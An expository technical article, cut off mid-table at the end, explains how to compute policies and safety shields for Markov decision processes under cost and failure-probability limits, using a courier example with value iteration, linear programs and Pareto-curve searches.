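# Computing shields and policies for stochastic systems under cost, safety and group fairness constraints

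## The model, the policy and the kinds of requirement

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system whose controller chooses actions with uncertain outcomes. The model lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state and, for each of those actions, the probability of each possible next state. Roboticists use MDPs to model machines that navigate buildings, and engineers use them for other systems in which sensors are noisy, hardware breaks or people get in the way.

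A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The classical task is to find the policy with the lowest average cost, and good algorithms for it have existed for decades. But there are usually other requirements too. The operator of a delivery robot wants it to use little energy and also wants the chance of a collision to stay below some limit. If the robot serves several neighbourhoods, a regulator may want it to serve them about equally well. These requirements can conflict, so one has to find out whether any policy meets them all before looking for the lowest-cost one that does. If a controller already exists, such as a neural network trained by trial and error, the same mathematics can be used to build a shield, which checks each of the controller's decisions and overrides those that would break a limit.

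### States, actions and policies

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define an MDP by a finite set $S$ of states with one initial state, a finite set $A$ of actions, and a function $\delta$ that gives the probability distribution over next states when action $a$ is taken in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. At least one action is available in every state, but some actions may be unavailable in some states. Modelling cost requires an additional function $c(s,a) \geq 0$, which gives the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

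For example, a courier has to take a parcel from a depot to one district. The model has three states, *depot*, *delivered* and *failed*, and two actions at the depot. The short route costs 2 and fails with probability 0.2. The long route costs 6 and fails with probability 0.02. The cost is incurred on departure, so a failed trip costs as much as a successful one. Once the parcel has arrived or gone missing, the system stays in that state and incurs no further cost.

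A policy $\pi$ takes the history so far, $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots s_t$, and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in $s_t$. A policy is memoryless if this distribution depends only on the current state $s_t$. A deterministic policy always puts probability 1 on a single action; any other policy is randomised. Fixing a policy removes all choice from the model and leaves a Markov chain, a random process in which every event has a definite probability.

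That makes it possible to define the two quantities at the centre of the subject. The failure probability of $\pi$ is the probability of ever reaching a state marked as bad. Its expected cost is the average, over all runs, of the total cost paid in a run:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The courier makes only one decision, so a policy comes down to a single number, the probability $p$ of taking the short route. Then

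$$\text{expected cost} = 2p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 4p, \qquad \text{failure probability} = 0.2p + 0.02(1-p) = 0.02 + 0.18p.$$

A courier who tosses a fair coin every morning pays 4 on average and fails on 11 days out of 100.

### The best value of one objective

Value iteration, a method that goes back to Richard Bellman in the 1950s, computes the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from each state. It keeps one number $x(s)$ per state. Bad states have the value 1 throughout, all other states start at 0, and each round replaces the number of every state that is not bad by

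$$x_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s')\, x_k(s').$$

In words: for each action, average the old numbers of the possible next states, then keep the smallest average. After $k$ rounds $x_k(s)$ is exactly the lowest possible probability of failing within $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, the numbers climb towards the lowest probability of ever failing. For cost, all states start at 0 and the update adds the price of the action:

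$$y_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s')\, y_k(s') \Big].$$

In both cases, an optimal policy takes an action in each state that attains the final minimum. Such a policy is memoryless and deterministic, and for a single objective of this kind, no policy that uses memory or randomisation can do better.

For the courier, one round of value iteration is enough. The lowest failure probability at the depot is $\min(0.2, 0.02) = 0.02$, on the long route, and the lowest expected cost is $\min(2, 6) = 2$, on the short route, so no policy attains both. Value iteration in this form handles one objective at a time and does not show the trade-off between them. Linear programming, another standard method for MDPs, can handle several limits at once.

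Most models need many rounds, because an action may leave the system where it was. In a small grid model that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, a robot that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put. If every attempt costs 1 and the robot keeps trying, each round replaces the previous estimate $y$ with $1 + 0.4y$. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.624, and they approach $5/3$, the true expected number of attempts.

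Value iteration can badly underestimate a probability if it stops as soon as its values change little between iterations. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.001 in every step, whatever the controller does. The probability that it eventually breaks down is 1, but value iteration produces 0.001, then about 0.002, then about 0.003. A program that stops once the values change by less than 0.01 will stop almost immediately and return a failure probability close to zero. This error is dangerous because the values approach the true probability from below, which makes the machine look safer than it is. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular software had this weakness until about a decade earlier, because standard value iteration gave lower bounds but no sound rule for stopping.

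Interval iteration fixes this by adding a second sequence that starts from above. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a version in which the upper values start at 1, except where the value is known to be 0, and the true value always lies between the two sequences. For the lowest failure probability, a search of the model's graph must first find every state from which some policy avoids failure forever and set its value to 0, since otherwise the upper values can get stuck above the true value. The stopping rule in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) is to stop once the gap is smaller than $2\varepsilon$, because the midpoint is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. For the machine above, the bounds after one round are 0.001 and 1, so the gap is still much too wide to stop.

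### Ways to write a requirement

The simplest requirements are that the failure probability is at most $\lambda$ and the expected cost is at most $\kappa$. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) combines these two requirements for a robot that must reach a goal while avoiding an erratically moving janitor. A set of requirements is feasible if at least one policy of the permitted kind meets all of them. Feasibility can therefore depend on whether the designer forbids randomized policies.

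*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways of writing a safety constraint in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns a policy by trial and error. They differ mainly in whether the limit applies to an average over runs, the share of runs that go wrong, every run, or every step of a run. In the courier example, with illustrative limits, the choice of form changes which policies satisfy the constraint.

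| Requirement | Short route | Long route | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability at most 0.1 | no (0.2) | yes (0.02) | no (0.11) |
| Expected cost at most 5 | yes (2) | no (6) | yes (4) |
| Every run costs at most 5 | yes | no | no |
| No run ever fails | no | no | no |

The coin toss keeps the expected cost under 5, but half its runs cost 6, so it breaks a limit of 5 on every run. That limit rules out the long route altogether, however rarely the courier would take it. No policy satisfies the requirement in the last row, because both routes sometimes fail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a drone that may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that behave very irregularly, in which case the realistic requirement is to allow only a small risk. Each of the three policies breaks one of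 the limits in the first two rows, but the two limits may still be feasible together, because the courier could also mix the routes in other proportions.

"Reaching a bad state" can describe many kinds of failure, because the designer can put extra information into the state. If a drone must arrive within 30 minutes, the designer adds a clock to the model and marks a state as bad if time has run out before the drone has arrived. Könighofer and colleagues describe the general method, which is to translate the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards a violation, and combine it with the MDP. This makes the model larger. For requirements in full linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a running time that is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

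A requirement also needs a horizon, the number of steps it covers. The machine that breaks down with probability 0.001 per step fails with probability 0.02 within 20 steps, 0.63 within 1,000 steps and 1 in unlimited time. A limit of 0.05 is easy to meet over 20 steps but infeasible over 1,000. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often work with a finite horizon, which might be the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. A fixed horizon of $h$ steps also removes the problem of deciding when to stop value iteration, because $h$ rounds give the exact answer. However, failures after step $h$ do not count, so a policy can meet the limit by delaying them until after the horizon.

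Discounting gradually reduces the weight of future costs. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies the cost of step $t$ (counting from 0) by $\gamma^t$. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the discounted total can never exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so it stays finite even over infinitely many steps. Discounting may be harmless when the cost is money or energy, but it can hide serious safety failures. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a breakdown that is certain to happen at step 30 has a weight of only $0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$ and so satisfies a limit of 0.05.

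A related substitution is to limit the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Much of the reinforcement learning literature does this because the constraint has the same mathematical form as the objective. Without discounting, this approach is cautious, since the probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. It can be far too cautious. If one run in a hundred enters a hazard and stays there for 50 steps, the failure probability is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.

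With discounting, a cost limit must be tightened before it implies a bound on the failure probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with a suitable cost function, a limit on expected discounted cost implies a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. For example, over steps 0 to 30 with $\gamma = 0.9$, any run that is ever unsafe has a discounted total of at least 0.042, so guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 0.05 this way requires a discounted limit of about $0.05 \times 0.042 \approx 0.002$. That limit would also rule out a policy that enters an unsafe state at step 0 with probability 0.05 and is safe afterwards, even though the policy satisfies the original requirement. If the failure probability is what matters, it seems better to constrain it directly and accept the harder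 computation.

### A rare large cost behind a small average

Suppose a toll bridge opens and gives the courier a third route with the same failure probability as the short one. On 99 days in 100 the bridge costs 1. On the remaining day it costs 101. The expected cost is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 101 = 2,$$

exactly that of the short route, and any limit on expected cost that admits one route admits the other. About large costs such a limit implies only what Markov's inequality gives: if costs are never negative and average $m$, at most a share $m/k$ of runs can cost $k$ or more. With an average of 2, up to 2 per cent of runs could cost 101.

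Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, use a commuter's journey to show that the best choice depends on the requirement. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, less than any other choice, but 71 minutes in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The train gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes in 99 per cent of runs, if the commuter waits when it is late. Someone who wants the shortest average journey should therefore drive, while someone who must arrive within 40 minutes with probability at least 0.95 can take the train. The latter is a percentile requirement, which has the form "total cost at most $\ell$ with probability at least $\alpha$".

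Randour and colleagues handle this by writing the running total into the state. Each state of the original model splits into copies, one for every total from 0 to the limit $\ell$ and one more for "over the limit", so a limit of 40 minutes turns each state into 42. The requirement then concerns the probability of reaching the destination in a copy that is still within the limit, and standard methods apply. The added states also require more computation. Minimising expected cost takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the percentile problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm very unlikely. The policy may also have to remember the running total. These difficulties are manageable when costs are small whole numbers, but can be an obstacle when costs are in the millions.

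### When the parcel may never arrive

The phrase "expected cost until delivery" can also mislead. PRISM, a standard program for analysing MDPs, treats the expected cost of reaching a goal as infinite whenever the probability of reaching it is below 1, according to its manual page *Reward-based properties*. PRISM's FAQ explains that if the cost stands for time, a run that never reaches the goal keeps accumulating it for ever, and even a tiny share of such runs makes the average infinite. In an MDP the lowest expected cost is finite exactly when some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

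No courier policy does, so under this definition the short route, the long route and every mixture of the two have infinite expected cost. No policy can meet any finite cost limit, whether 5 or 5 million, so the requirement can't be used to distinguish between policies.

There are several ways to repair this, and they can favour different routes. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) studies a finite penalty $D$ for entering a state from which the goal is unreachable. For the courier, the short route then costs $2 + 0.2D$ and the long route $6 + 0.02D$, so the short route is better when $D$ is below about 22 and the long route is better above that. Somebody has to choose $D$. The same paper also treats an infinite penalty by a strict order of priorities, first maximising the probability of reaching the goal and then minimising cost among the policies that achieve that maximum.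 This selects the long route, however much it costs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant with the same priorities that also counts the cost of a failing run until the goal becomes unreachable.

Another fix is to consider only successful runs. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) studies the expected value given that the run reaches the goal. Junges and colleagues define the expected cost of reaching a goal as a sum over the runs that reach it, so failed runs contribute nothing. The courier's figures under each convention are as follows.

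| Meaning of "expected cost" | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost until delivery, infinite if the parcel never arrives | infinite | infinite |
| Cost until delivery, with failed runs at 0 | 1.6 | 5.88 |
| Average over successful runs only | 2 | 6 |
| Cost plus a penalty of 50 for failure | 12 | 7 |
| Total cost of the run, however it ends | 2 | 6 |

Failure lowers the figures in the second row. In models with more steps, it can also lower those in the third, because a courier who abandons the parcel whenever the trip becomes expensive removes the expensive runs from the average. Both conventions are therefore risky without a separate limit on the probability of failure. The last row matches the definition of expected cost given above. It includes the cost of failed trips, and it is finite here because a run incurs no cost after delivery or failure. This definition keeps cost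 and failure separate, each with its own limit, so the modeller doesn't have to assign a cost to a lost parcel.

### Computing a policy or supervising a controller

Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish two tasks. Verification means checking whether every policy meets a requirement. In the courier example with a failure limit of 0.1, not every policy does, because the short route exceeds the limit. Synthesis means finding a single policy that meets the requirement, such as taking the long route.

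A shield is used when somebody else's controller makes the decisions. It checks each proposed action and either allows or replaces it. Suppose an app picks the courier's route by rules that nobody has inspected, and the failure limit is 0.1. A very simple shield allows the long route and replaces the short route with the long one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history and the controller's proposed choice, which may be random, and returns the choice to carry out. The definition does not include the controller's inner workings, so one shield has to work with every controller.

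Ideally, a shield would make every controller meet the limit and leave unchanged any controller that already met it. The simple shield does only the first. For example, an app that sends the courier down the short route one day in ten has a failure probability of 0.038, well within the limit, but the shield still overrides it on those days. A shield is more permissive if it leaves more policies unchanged, and the simple shield is not very permissive.

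*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places a shield either before the learning controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it overwrites an action only if that action is unsafe. Neither arrangement works if no action counts as safe, as would be the case for the courier under the rule that no run may ever fail. Könighofer and colleagues see lowering the safety requirement, where possible, as the only practical way out.

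The best policy often cannot be computed outright, because the full problem is too large or part of it is unknown, so a shield is combined with another controller. The shield's model can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, which can make it much smaller than a model of the whole task. In the problem of Junges and colleagues, the robot learns the cost of each movement only by driving over the ground, while the probabilities that matter for safety are known in advance. A shield protects only against dangers that its model contains. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will let the controller enter it.

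### Origins

The subject has three roots. The first is operations research and control theory, which supplied the constrained MDP, in which one optimises an average subject to limits on other averages. Wachi and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 work for it. The second is model checking, the automatic comparison of a system model with a formal requirement. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues showed in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) how to decide, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, whether one policy can satisfy several properties with given probabilities. They built on techniques that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis had developed for MDPs with a single objective. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger had used closely related linear programs in 2006 for several discounted rewards, but the problem is harder without discounting because the expected number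 of visits to a state can be infinite. Later authors added expected costs to the 2008 method. The third and most recent root is shielding. Könighofer and colleagues trace it to a 2015 paper on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. They relate it to the supervisory control theory that Ramadge and Wonham published in 1987, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of the controllers below it. Shielding was applied to reinforcement learning within about two years of the 2015 paper. Early shields aimed to exclude failure altogether, and shields that tolerate a small probability of failure are more recent.

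## Checking whether any policy meets all the limits, and finding the cheapest one

Neither route alone, nor choosing between them with a fair coin, meets both of the courier's limits, a failure probability of at most 0.1 and an expected cost of at most 5. Other mixtures are easy to try by hand when there is only one decision, but a realistic model has too many policies to list, and some of them depend on the history. A linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, can search all of them at once.

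### The linear program

The program solves for $y(s,a)$, the expected number of times the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run, rather than for the probability of each action. Expected cost and failure probability are linear in these counts, but not in the action probabilities once a state can recur.

Call a state an end state if nothing that matters can happen after it. The courier's end states are *delivered* and *failed*. Let $T$ be the set of all other states and $B$ the set of bad end states. (If the system carries on and keeps costing money after a failure, the designer adds a "has failed" marker to the state, so that each run enters a bad state only once in the program's accounting.) Every state $s$ in $T$ has one flow equation:

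$$\sum_{a \in A(s)} y(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \sum_{s' \in T} \sum_{a \in A(s')} \delta(s',a)(s)\, y(s',a).$$

The left side is the expected number of departures from $s$. The right side is the expected number of arrivals, where $\alpha(s)$ is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. The program then minimises expected cost under the failure limit:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s \in T} \sum_{a \in A(s)} c(s,a)\, y(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in T} \sum_{a \in A(s)} y(s,a) \sum_{b \in B} \delta(s,a)(b) \leq \lambda, \quad y \geq 0.$$

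The sum in the failure constraint is the expected number of entries into a bad state. A run enters a bad state at most once, so this number equals the failure probability. To also impose a cost limit, one can add a second inequality or compare the minimum cost with $\kappa$.

For the courier the program has two unknowns:

$$\text{minimise } 2y_{\text{short}} + 6y_{\text{long}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_{\text{short}} + y_{\text{long}} = 1, \quad 0.2y_{\text{short}} + 0.02y_{\text{long}} \leq 0.1.$$

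The long route's failure probability is 0.08 below the limit. Switching entirely to the short route would raise the failure probability by 0.18 and lower the expected cost by 4. The best policy raises the failure probability exactly to the limit, so it takes the short route with probability $0.08/0.18 = 4/9$ and has an expected cost of $38/9 \approx 4.22$. This is below the cost limit, so both limits can be met together.

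In general, the policy comes from dividing each count by the total for its state:

$$\pi(s)(a) = \frac{y(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in A(s)} y(s,a')}.$$

If the total is zero, the policy never visits the state and can choose any action there. The program has one equation per state and one inequality per limit, so a solution at a corner of the feasible region gives a policy that chooses randomly in only a few states. With a single limit, it needs to do so in at most one state.

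Counts can exceed 1 when a state can recur. Suppose another courier stands at a jammed gate. Forcing it costs 1. The gate opens with probability 0.5, the parcel breaks with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.4 the gate stays shut and the courier has to choose again. A detour costs 3 and always works. The flow equation is $y_{\text{force}} + y_{\text{detour}} = 1 + 0.4y_{\text{force}}$, and the failure probability is $0.1y_{\text{force}}$. With a failure limit of 0.1, the lowest expected cost is 2.2, at $y_{\text{force}} = 1$ and $y_{\text{detour}} = 0.4$. The policy forces the gate with probability $1/1.4 = 5/7$ on every visit.

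A courier who forces the gate once, and takes the detour if it stays shut, has the same counts and so the same failure probability and expected cost. That policy uses memory but improves neither average. Etessami and colleagues proved this in general for several sets of target states that the system never leaves once it enters them. If any policy reaches these sets with the required probabilities, the flow equations have a solution that meets the requirements, and the memoryless policy read off from it meets them too. The memoryless policy matches only the averages, though. The courier who remembers never incurs a cost above 4, while the one who randomises on every visit might force the gate ten times.

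### When the counts are infinite

The program works only if the counts are finite. Suppose the first courier may also wait at the depot at no cost. A courier who waits forever never fails and incurs no cost, so this policy meets every limit. Its flow equation is $y_{\text{wait}} = 1 + y_{\text{wait}}$, which has no finite solution. A program that doesn't handle this case would exclude the policy, and might be infeasible even though waiting meets the limits.

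Etessami and colleagues deal with lower limits on the probability of reaching targets, where infinite counts are easy to avoid. They delete the states from which no target is reachable. If a policy still gets stuck somewhere, they switch it at that point to one that has some chance of reaching a target, which can only raise the probabilities. If the chance of finishing within $n$ steps is at least $\varepsilon$ from every remaining state, the chance of still running after $kn$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. A run therefore lasts at most $n/\varepsilon$ steps on average, so every count is finite.

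With upper limits on cost and failure, that switch could do harm, because it might replace free waiting with an expensive or dangerous trip. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) gives a construction that suits this case better. It uses end components, which are sets of states and actions that let the system stay inside forever and get from any state to any other. If everything inside an end component is free, the method merges its states into one and adds an action that represents staying there forever and leads to an end state. For the waiting courier, giving this new action a count of 1 solves the problem.

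End components in which some action has a positive cost don't need to be merged. After the merging, any policy with an infinite expected number of steps also has infinite expected cost, so the program excludes only policies that would exceed every finite cost limit.

### Proving that no policy will do

Now lower the courier's cost limit from 5 to 4 and keep the failure limit at 0.1. The cheapest policy within the failure limit costs 4.22, so the two limits are infeasible. There is also a short proof that doesn't depend on trusting the solver. For a courier who takes the short route with probability $p$,

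$$\text{failure} + 0.045 \times \text{cost} = (0.02 + 0.18p) + 0.045(6 - 4p) = 0.29.$$

The terms in $p$ cancel, so every policy has the value 0.29. A policy that met both limits would have a value of at most $0.1 + 0.045 \times 4 = 0.28$, so no policy meets both.

The same argument works for any model and any number of limits. We choose nonnegative weights and find the smallest weighted sum that any policy can achieve. If it is greater than the weighted sum of the limits, no policy can meet them all. The weights don't have to give every policy the same weighted sum, as they do here, and they don't have to be exact. For the courier, any cost weight strictly between 0.04 and 0.05 proves that the limits are infeasible. A cost weight of 0.1 doesn't, because the short route's weighted sum is 0.4, which is below the limits' weighted sum of 0.5.

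If randomised policies are allowed, suitable weights always exist when the limits are infeasible. If two policies have the values $u$ and $v$, a courier who tosses a coin at the start to choose between them has a value on the line between $u$ and $v$. The set of achievable values is therefore convex (it has no dents). In a finite model with finite totals it is also closed, so a straight line (or a plane, with more objectives) can separate it from any target out of reach. Without randomisation, suitable weights may not exist. For example, neither of the courier's pure routes meets limits of 0.1 and 5, but no weights can prove this because a mixture of the routes meets both limits.

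In a model with many states, the certificate consists of the weights and one number $x(s)$ per state in $T$. To verify it, one checks the following inequality for every state and action:

$$x(s) \leq w_c\, c(s,a) + w_f \sum_{b \in B} \delta(s,a)(b) + \sum_{s' \in T} \delta(s,a)(s')\, x(s').$$

If all the inequalities hold, and the model has been cleaned up as described above, no policy has a weighted sum below $x$ at the initial state. With weights of 1 for failure and 0.125 for cost, and $x = 0.375$ at the jammed gate, forcing gives $0.125 + 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.375$ and the detour gives $0.125 \times 3 = 0.375$, so both inequalities hold. A failure limit of 0.1 and a cost limit of 2 allow a sum of at most 0.35, which is below 0.375, so no policy meets both limits. A program can check the inequalities in one pass through the model, using exact fractions.

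The weights also show how far the limits would have to move. For the courier, a cost limit of 4 requires a failure limit of at least $0.29 - 0.18 = 0.11$. At a penalty of $1/0.045 \approx 22.2$ per lost parcel, the two routes cost the same, and so does every mixture of them. Any other penalty selects a single route. No penalty singles out the 4/9 mixture that the limit requires, so tuning a penalty is a poor substitute for a constraint when the best policy is a mixture.

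### Weighted sums for large models

A linear program for a model with a million states needs at least a million equations, and solvers may run out of memory. Limits that apply only to the first $k$ steps make the program larger, because it then needs a copy of each state for every step. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) avoids both difficulties by solving a sequence of single-objective problems with value iteration.

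For the courier, the method starts with one objective at a time:

1. Minimise failure alone. The answer is the long route, whose point is $(0.02, 6)$, with failure first and cost second. It follows that no policy has a failure probability below 0.02.
2. Minimise cost alone. The answer is the short route at $(0.2, 2)$, and no policy costs less than 2.
3. See whether a mixture of the known points meets the limits. For a failure limit of 0.1 and a cost limit of 5, any mixture that takes the short route with probability between 1/4 and 4/9 does, and the search is over.
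4. If the cost limit is 4, no mixture is good enough. Choose weights that separate the target from the known mixtures, here 1 and 0.045, and minimise the weighted sum. The minimum is 0.29 and the target allows 0.28, so the limits are infeasible.

In a larger model, step 4 may instead find a policy whose weighted sum is no greater than the target's. The search then adds that policy's point to the known points and repeats steps 3 and 4. Each round gives a point that some policy achieves and a half-space (the region on one side of a line or plane) that must contain every achievable point. The search stops when the target is among the mixtures or outside a half-space.

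To optimise a weighted sum, value iteration gives each action a single combined price. For failure weight $w_f$ and cost weight $w_c$ the update is

$$z_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \Big[ w_c\, c(s,a) + w_f \sum_{b \in B} \delta(s,a)(b) + \sum_{s' \in T} \delta(s,a)(s')\, z_k(s') \Big].$$

The result is a memoryless deterministic policy. The algorithm then fixes the policy's actions and computes its failure probability and expected cost separately, which gives the new point. If some limits cover only the first $k$ steps and others cover the whole run, the algorithm first solves the part with no step bound and then works backwards through the $k$ steps. The policy can then use a different rule at each of those steps and follows one fixed rule afterwards.

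A search that gives cost a weight of zero minimises failure alone, so it may return a policy with infinite cost. For example, if the courier could also circle the depot for ever at a cost of 1 per step, circling would have a failure probability of 0, but its infinite cost would make its point useless. Quatmann and Katoen therefore explicitly restrict the optimisation to policies that eventually leave every end component in which a total keeps growing.

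The final policy is a mixture of the deterministic policies found by the search, and it must pick one of them at random before the run starts and follow it throughout. At the jammed gate, "always force" has a failure probability of 1/6 and an expected cost of 5/3, while "always detour" has a failure probability of 0 and an expected cost of 3. Picking "always force" with probability 0.6 gives a failure probability of 0.1 and an expected cost of 2.2, the same values as the linear program. Making a new random choice at every visit, with probability 0.6 of forcing, gives a failure probability of about 0.079 and an expected cost of about 2.37, which would exceed a cost limit of 2.3.

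Each round finds a new face of the set of achievable points, so the search must end. But the number of faces can be exponential in the size of the model, whereas the linear program always takes polynomial time. In practice the search is usually faster, because it needs few rounds. Forejt and colleagues needed between two and eight points to find a best value in their benchmarks. They choose the new weights so that the separating line lies as far as possible from the known points, which requires solving only a tiny linear program.

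### Three kinds of query

The same search answers three kinds of query. For an achievability query, it determines whether any policy meets all the limits, as in the four steps above. For a numerical query, it finds the best value of one objective under limits on the others, such as the lowest expected cost with a failure probability of at most 0.1. For a Pareto query, it finds the whole Pareto curve, which is the set of value combinations where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

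For a numerical query, the algorithm keeps the best value that any known mixture attains. After the first two points, the courier's best known cost is 4.22. The algorithm then minimises the weighted sum with weights 1 and 0.045. The minimum, 0.29, equals the weighted sum at $(0.1, 4.22)$, so no policy that meets the limits has a lower cost.

For a Pareto query with two objectives, the algorithm finds the largest gap between the known mixtures and the half-spaces. The first two half-spaces allow a policy at $(0.02, 2)$, which would be as safe as the long route and as cheap as the short one. The next weighted sum rules out this point and shows that the courier's Pareto curve is the straight line between the two routes. In general, the curve consists of many line segments, and the algorithm stops once the largest gap is below a tolerance.

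A tolerance is necessary because the exact Pareto curve can have too many corners to list in polynomial time. Etessami and colleagues constructed models with $n$ states and only two targets whose curves have $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners, which grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. When the probabilities are to be maximised, they can approximate the curve in time polynomial in the size of the model and in $1/\varepsilon$. Their method finds a set of achievable points such that every achievable combination is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times some point in the set.

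Requirements joined by "or" need one query for each alternative. For example, an operator who would accept either a failure probability of at most 0.1 with cost at most 4, or a failure probability of at most 0.05 with cost at most 6, can run two queries. With many such choices, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the requirement, but for a fixed requirement the work stays polynomial in the size of the model.

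### Systems that never stop

A delivery company that plans to run indefinitely has an infinite total cost whatever it does, so the natural measure is the long-run average, the limit of the cost per step as the number of steps grows. Some of its costs may still be one-off totals. Suppose it can keep an old van that costs 5 a day, or pay 300 for a new one that costs 4 a day. If we write the average daily cost first and the purchase cost second, the two choices correspond to the points $(5, 0)$ and $(4, 300)$.

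Quatmann and Katoen extended the weighted-sum method to such combinations. A weighted sum of long-run averages equals the long-run average of the weighted sum of the costs, so a standard algorithm can find the best average $v$ for staying in each end component for ever. The method then replaces the component with a single state whose "stay" action adds $v$ once. The resulting problem has only totals, including the company's purchase cost. A policy can stay in a component for ever only if the totals no longer grow there, so the algorithm looks for averages only in end components that add nothing to the totals.

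They also lifted a restriction in the method of Forejt and colleagues, which can't minimise one total while maximising another when neither has a step limit, because value iteration is unreliable when a model has both positive and negative rewards. The restriction doesn't affect the courier's problem, where failure and cost are both minimised. In 2012, it would have affected an operator who also wanted to maximise the expected number of parcels delivered over the whole run.

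### Numerical error and checking the result

Most solvers use rounded arithmetic, and the best policy is usually exactly at a limit. If a program rounds the courier's $4/9$ up to 0.4445, the failure probability is 0.10001 and the policy breaks the limit. Rounding down to 0.4444 lowers the failure probability to 0.099992, which meets the limit at almost the same cost. Loops magnify errors. If a state returns to itself with probability 0.999, an error of $10^{-6}$ in its flow equation changes its count by 0.001.

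If value iteration stops early, its values are still too low, so the search may record a point that the policy doesn't achieve and then report that the limits can be met. Forejt and colleagues used PRISM's usual stopping threshold of $10^{-6}$ and found that smaller thresholds gave very similar results. This suggests that stopping early had little effect on their benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the same holds for other models.

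Quatmann and Katoen's search prevents numerical error from producing a false answer, as long as every single-objective calculation comes with a valid error bound. They place the half-space at a guaranteed bound on the best weighted sum, even if no policy attains that bound, and compute the new point separately from the policy found. The known mixtures therefore always lie inside the true set of achievable points, and the half-spaces always contain that set, so the search can stop at any time with valid bounds on both sides. For example, if a rough calculation shows only that the courier's weighted sum is at least 0.285, the infeasibility proof still holds because 0.285 exceeds 0.28. If the lower bound is only 0.275, the question remains open until the calculation becomes more precise.

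Whichever method produces the policy, it is worth checking the policy on its induced Markov chain. With the policy fixed there is nothing left to optimise, so each quantity is the solution of a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. For the jammed gate and the policy that forces it with probability 5/7, let $f$ be the failure probability and $C$ the expected cost:

$$f = \tfrac{5}{7}(0.1 + 0.4f), \qquad C = \tfrac{5}{7}(1 + 0.4C) + \tfrac{2}{7} \times 3.$$

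The solutions are $f = 0.1$ and $C = 2.2$, which match the program's values. To check a policy that starts with a toss, one checks each deterministic policy separately and averages the results. If the check fails by a tiny amount, solving the original program again with a slightly tighter limit usually fixes it. A failed check rules out only the policy checked, so weights are still needed to show that the limits are infeasible.

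### Looking for the best compromise

If an achievability query returns "no", the designer must decide which limit to relax. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a convex query for this situation, which keeps some limits as hard constraints and minimises a convex function of all the objective values, such as the squared distance from a set of desired thresholds. A numerical query is the special case in which the function is a single objective.

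The algorithm keeps an inner region of known mixtures and an outer region bounded by half-spaces, as before. In each round, it finds the best-scoring point in the part of the outer region that satisfies the hard limits. No policy that meets those limits can score better, so this score is a bound. The algorithm then finds the nearest point in the inner region, which some policy achieves. If that point meets the hard limits and its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the bound, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the direction from the achieved point to the best-scoring point as the next weights. If no part of the outer region satisfies the hard limits, the query is infeasible.

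Su and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose neural controller sometimes reacts late. A switch can hand over to one of two simpler controllers once the delay exceeds 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, and the designer has to choose among these four settings or mix them. One query asked for thresholds on four quantities that turned out to be infeasible together. The convex query returned the nearest achievable combination:

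| Quantity | Threshold | Nearest achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| Controller cost | 1.9 | 1.9 |
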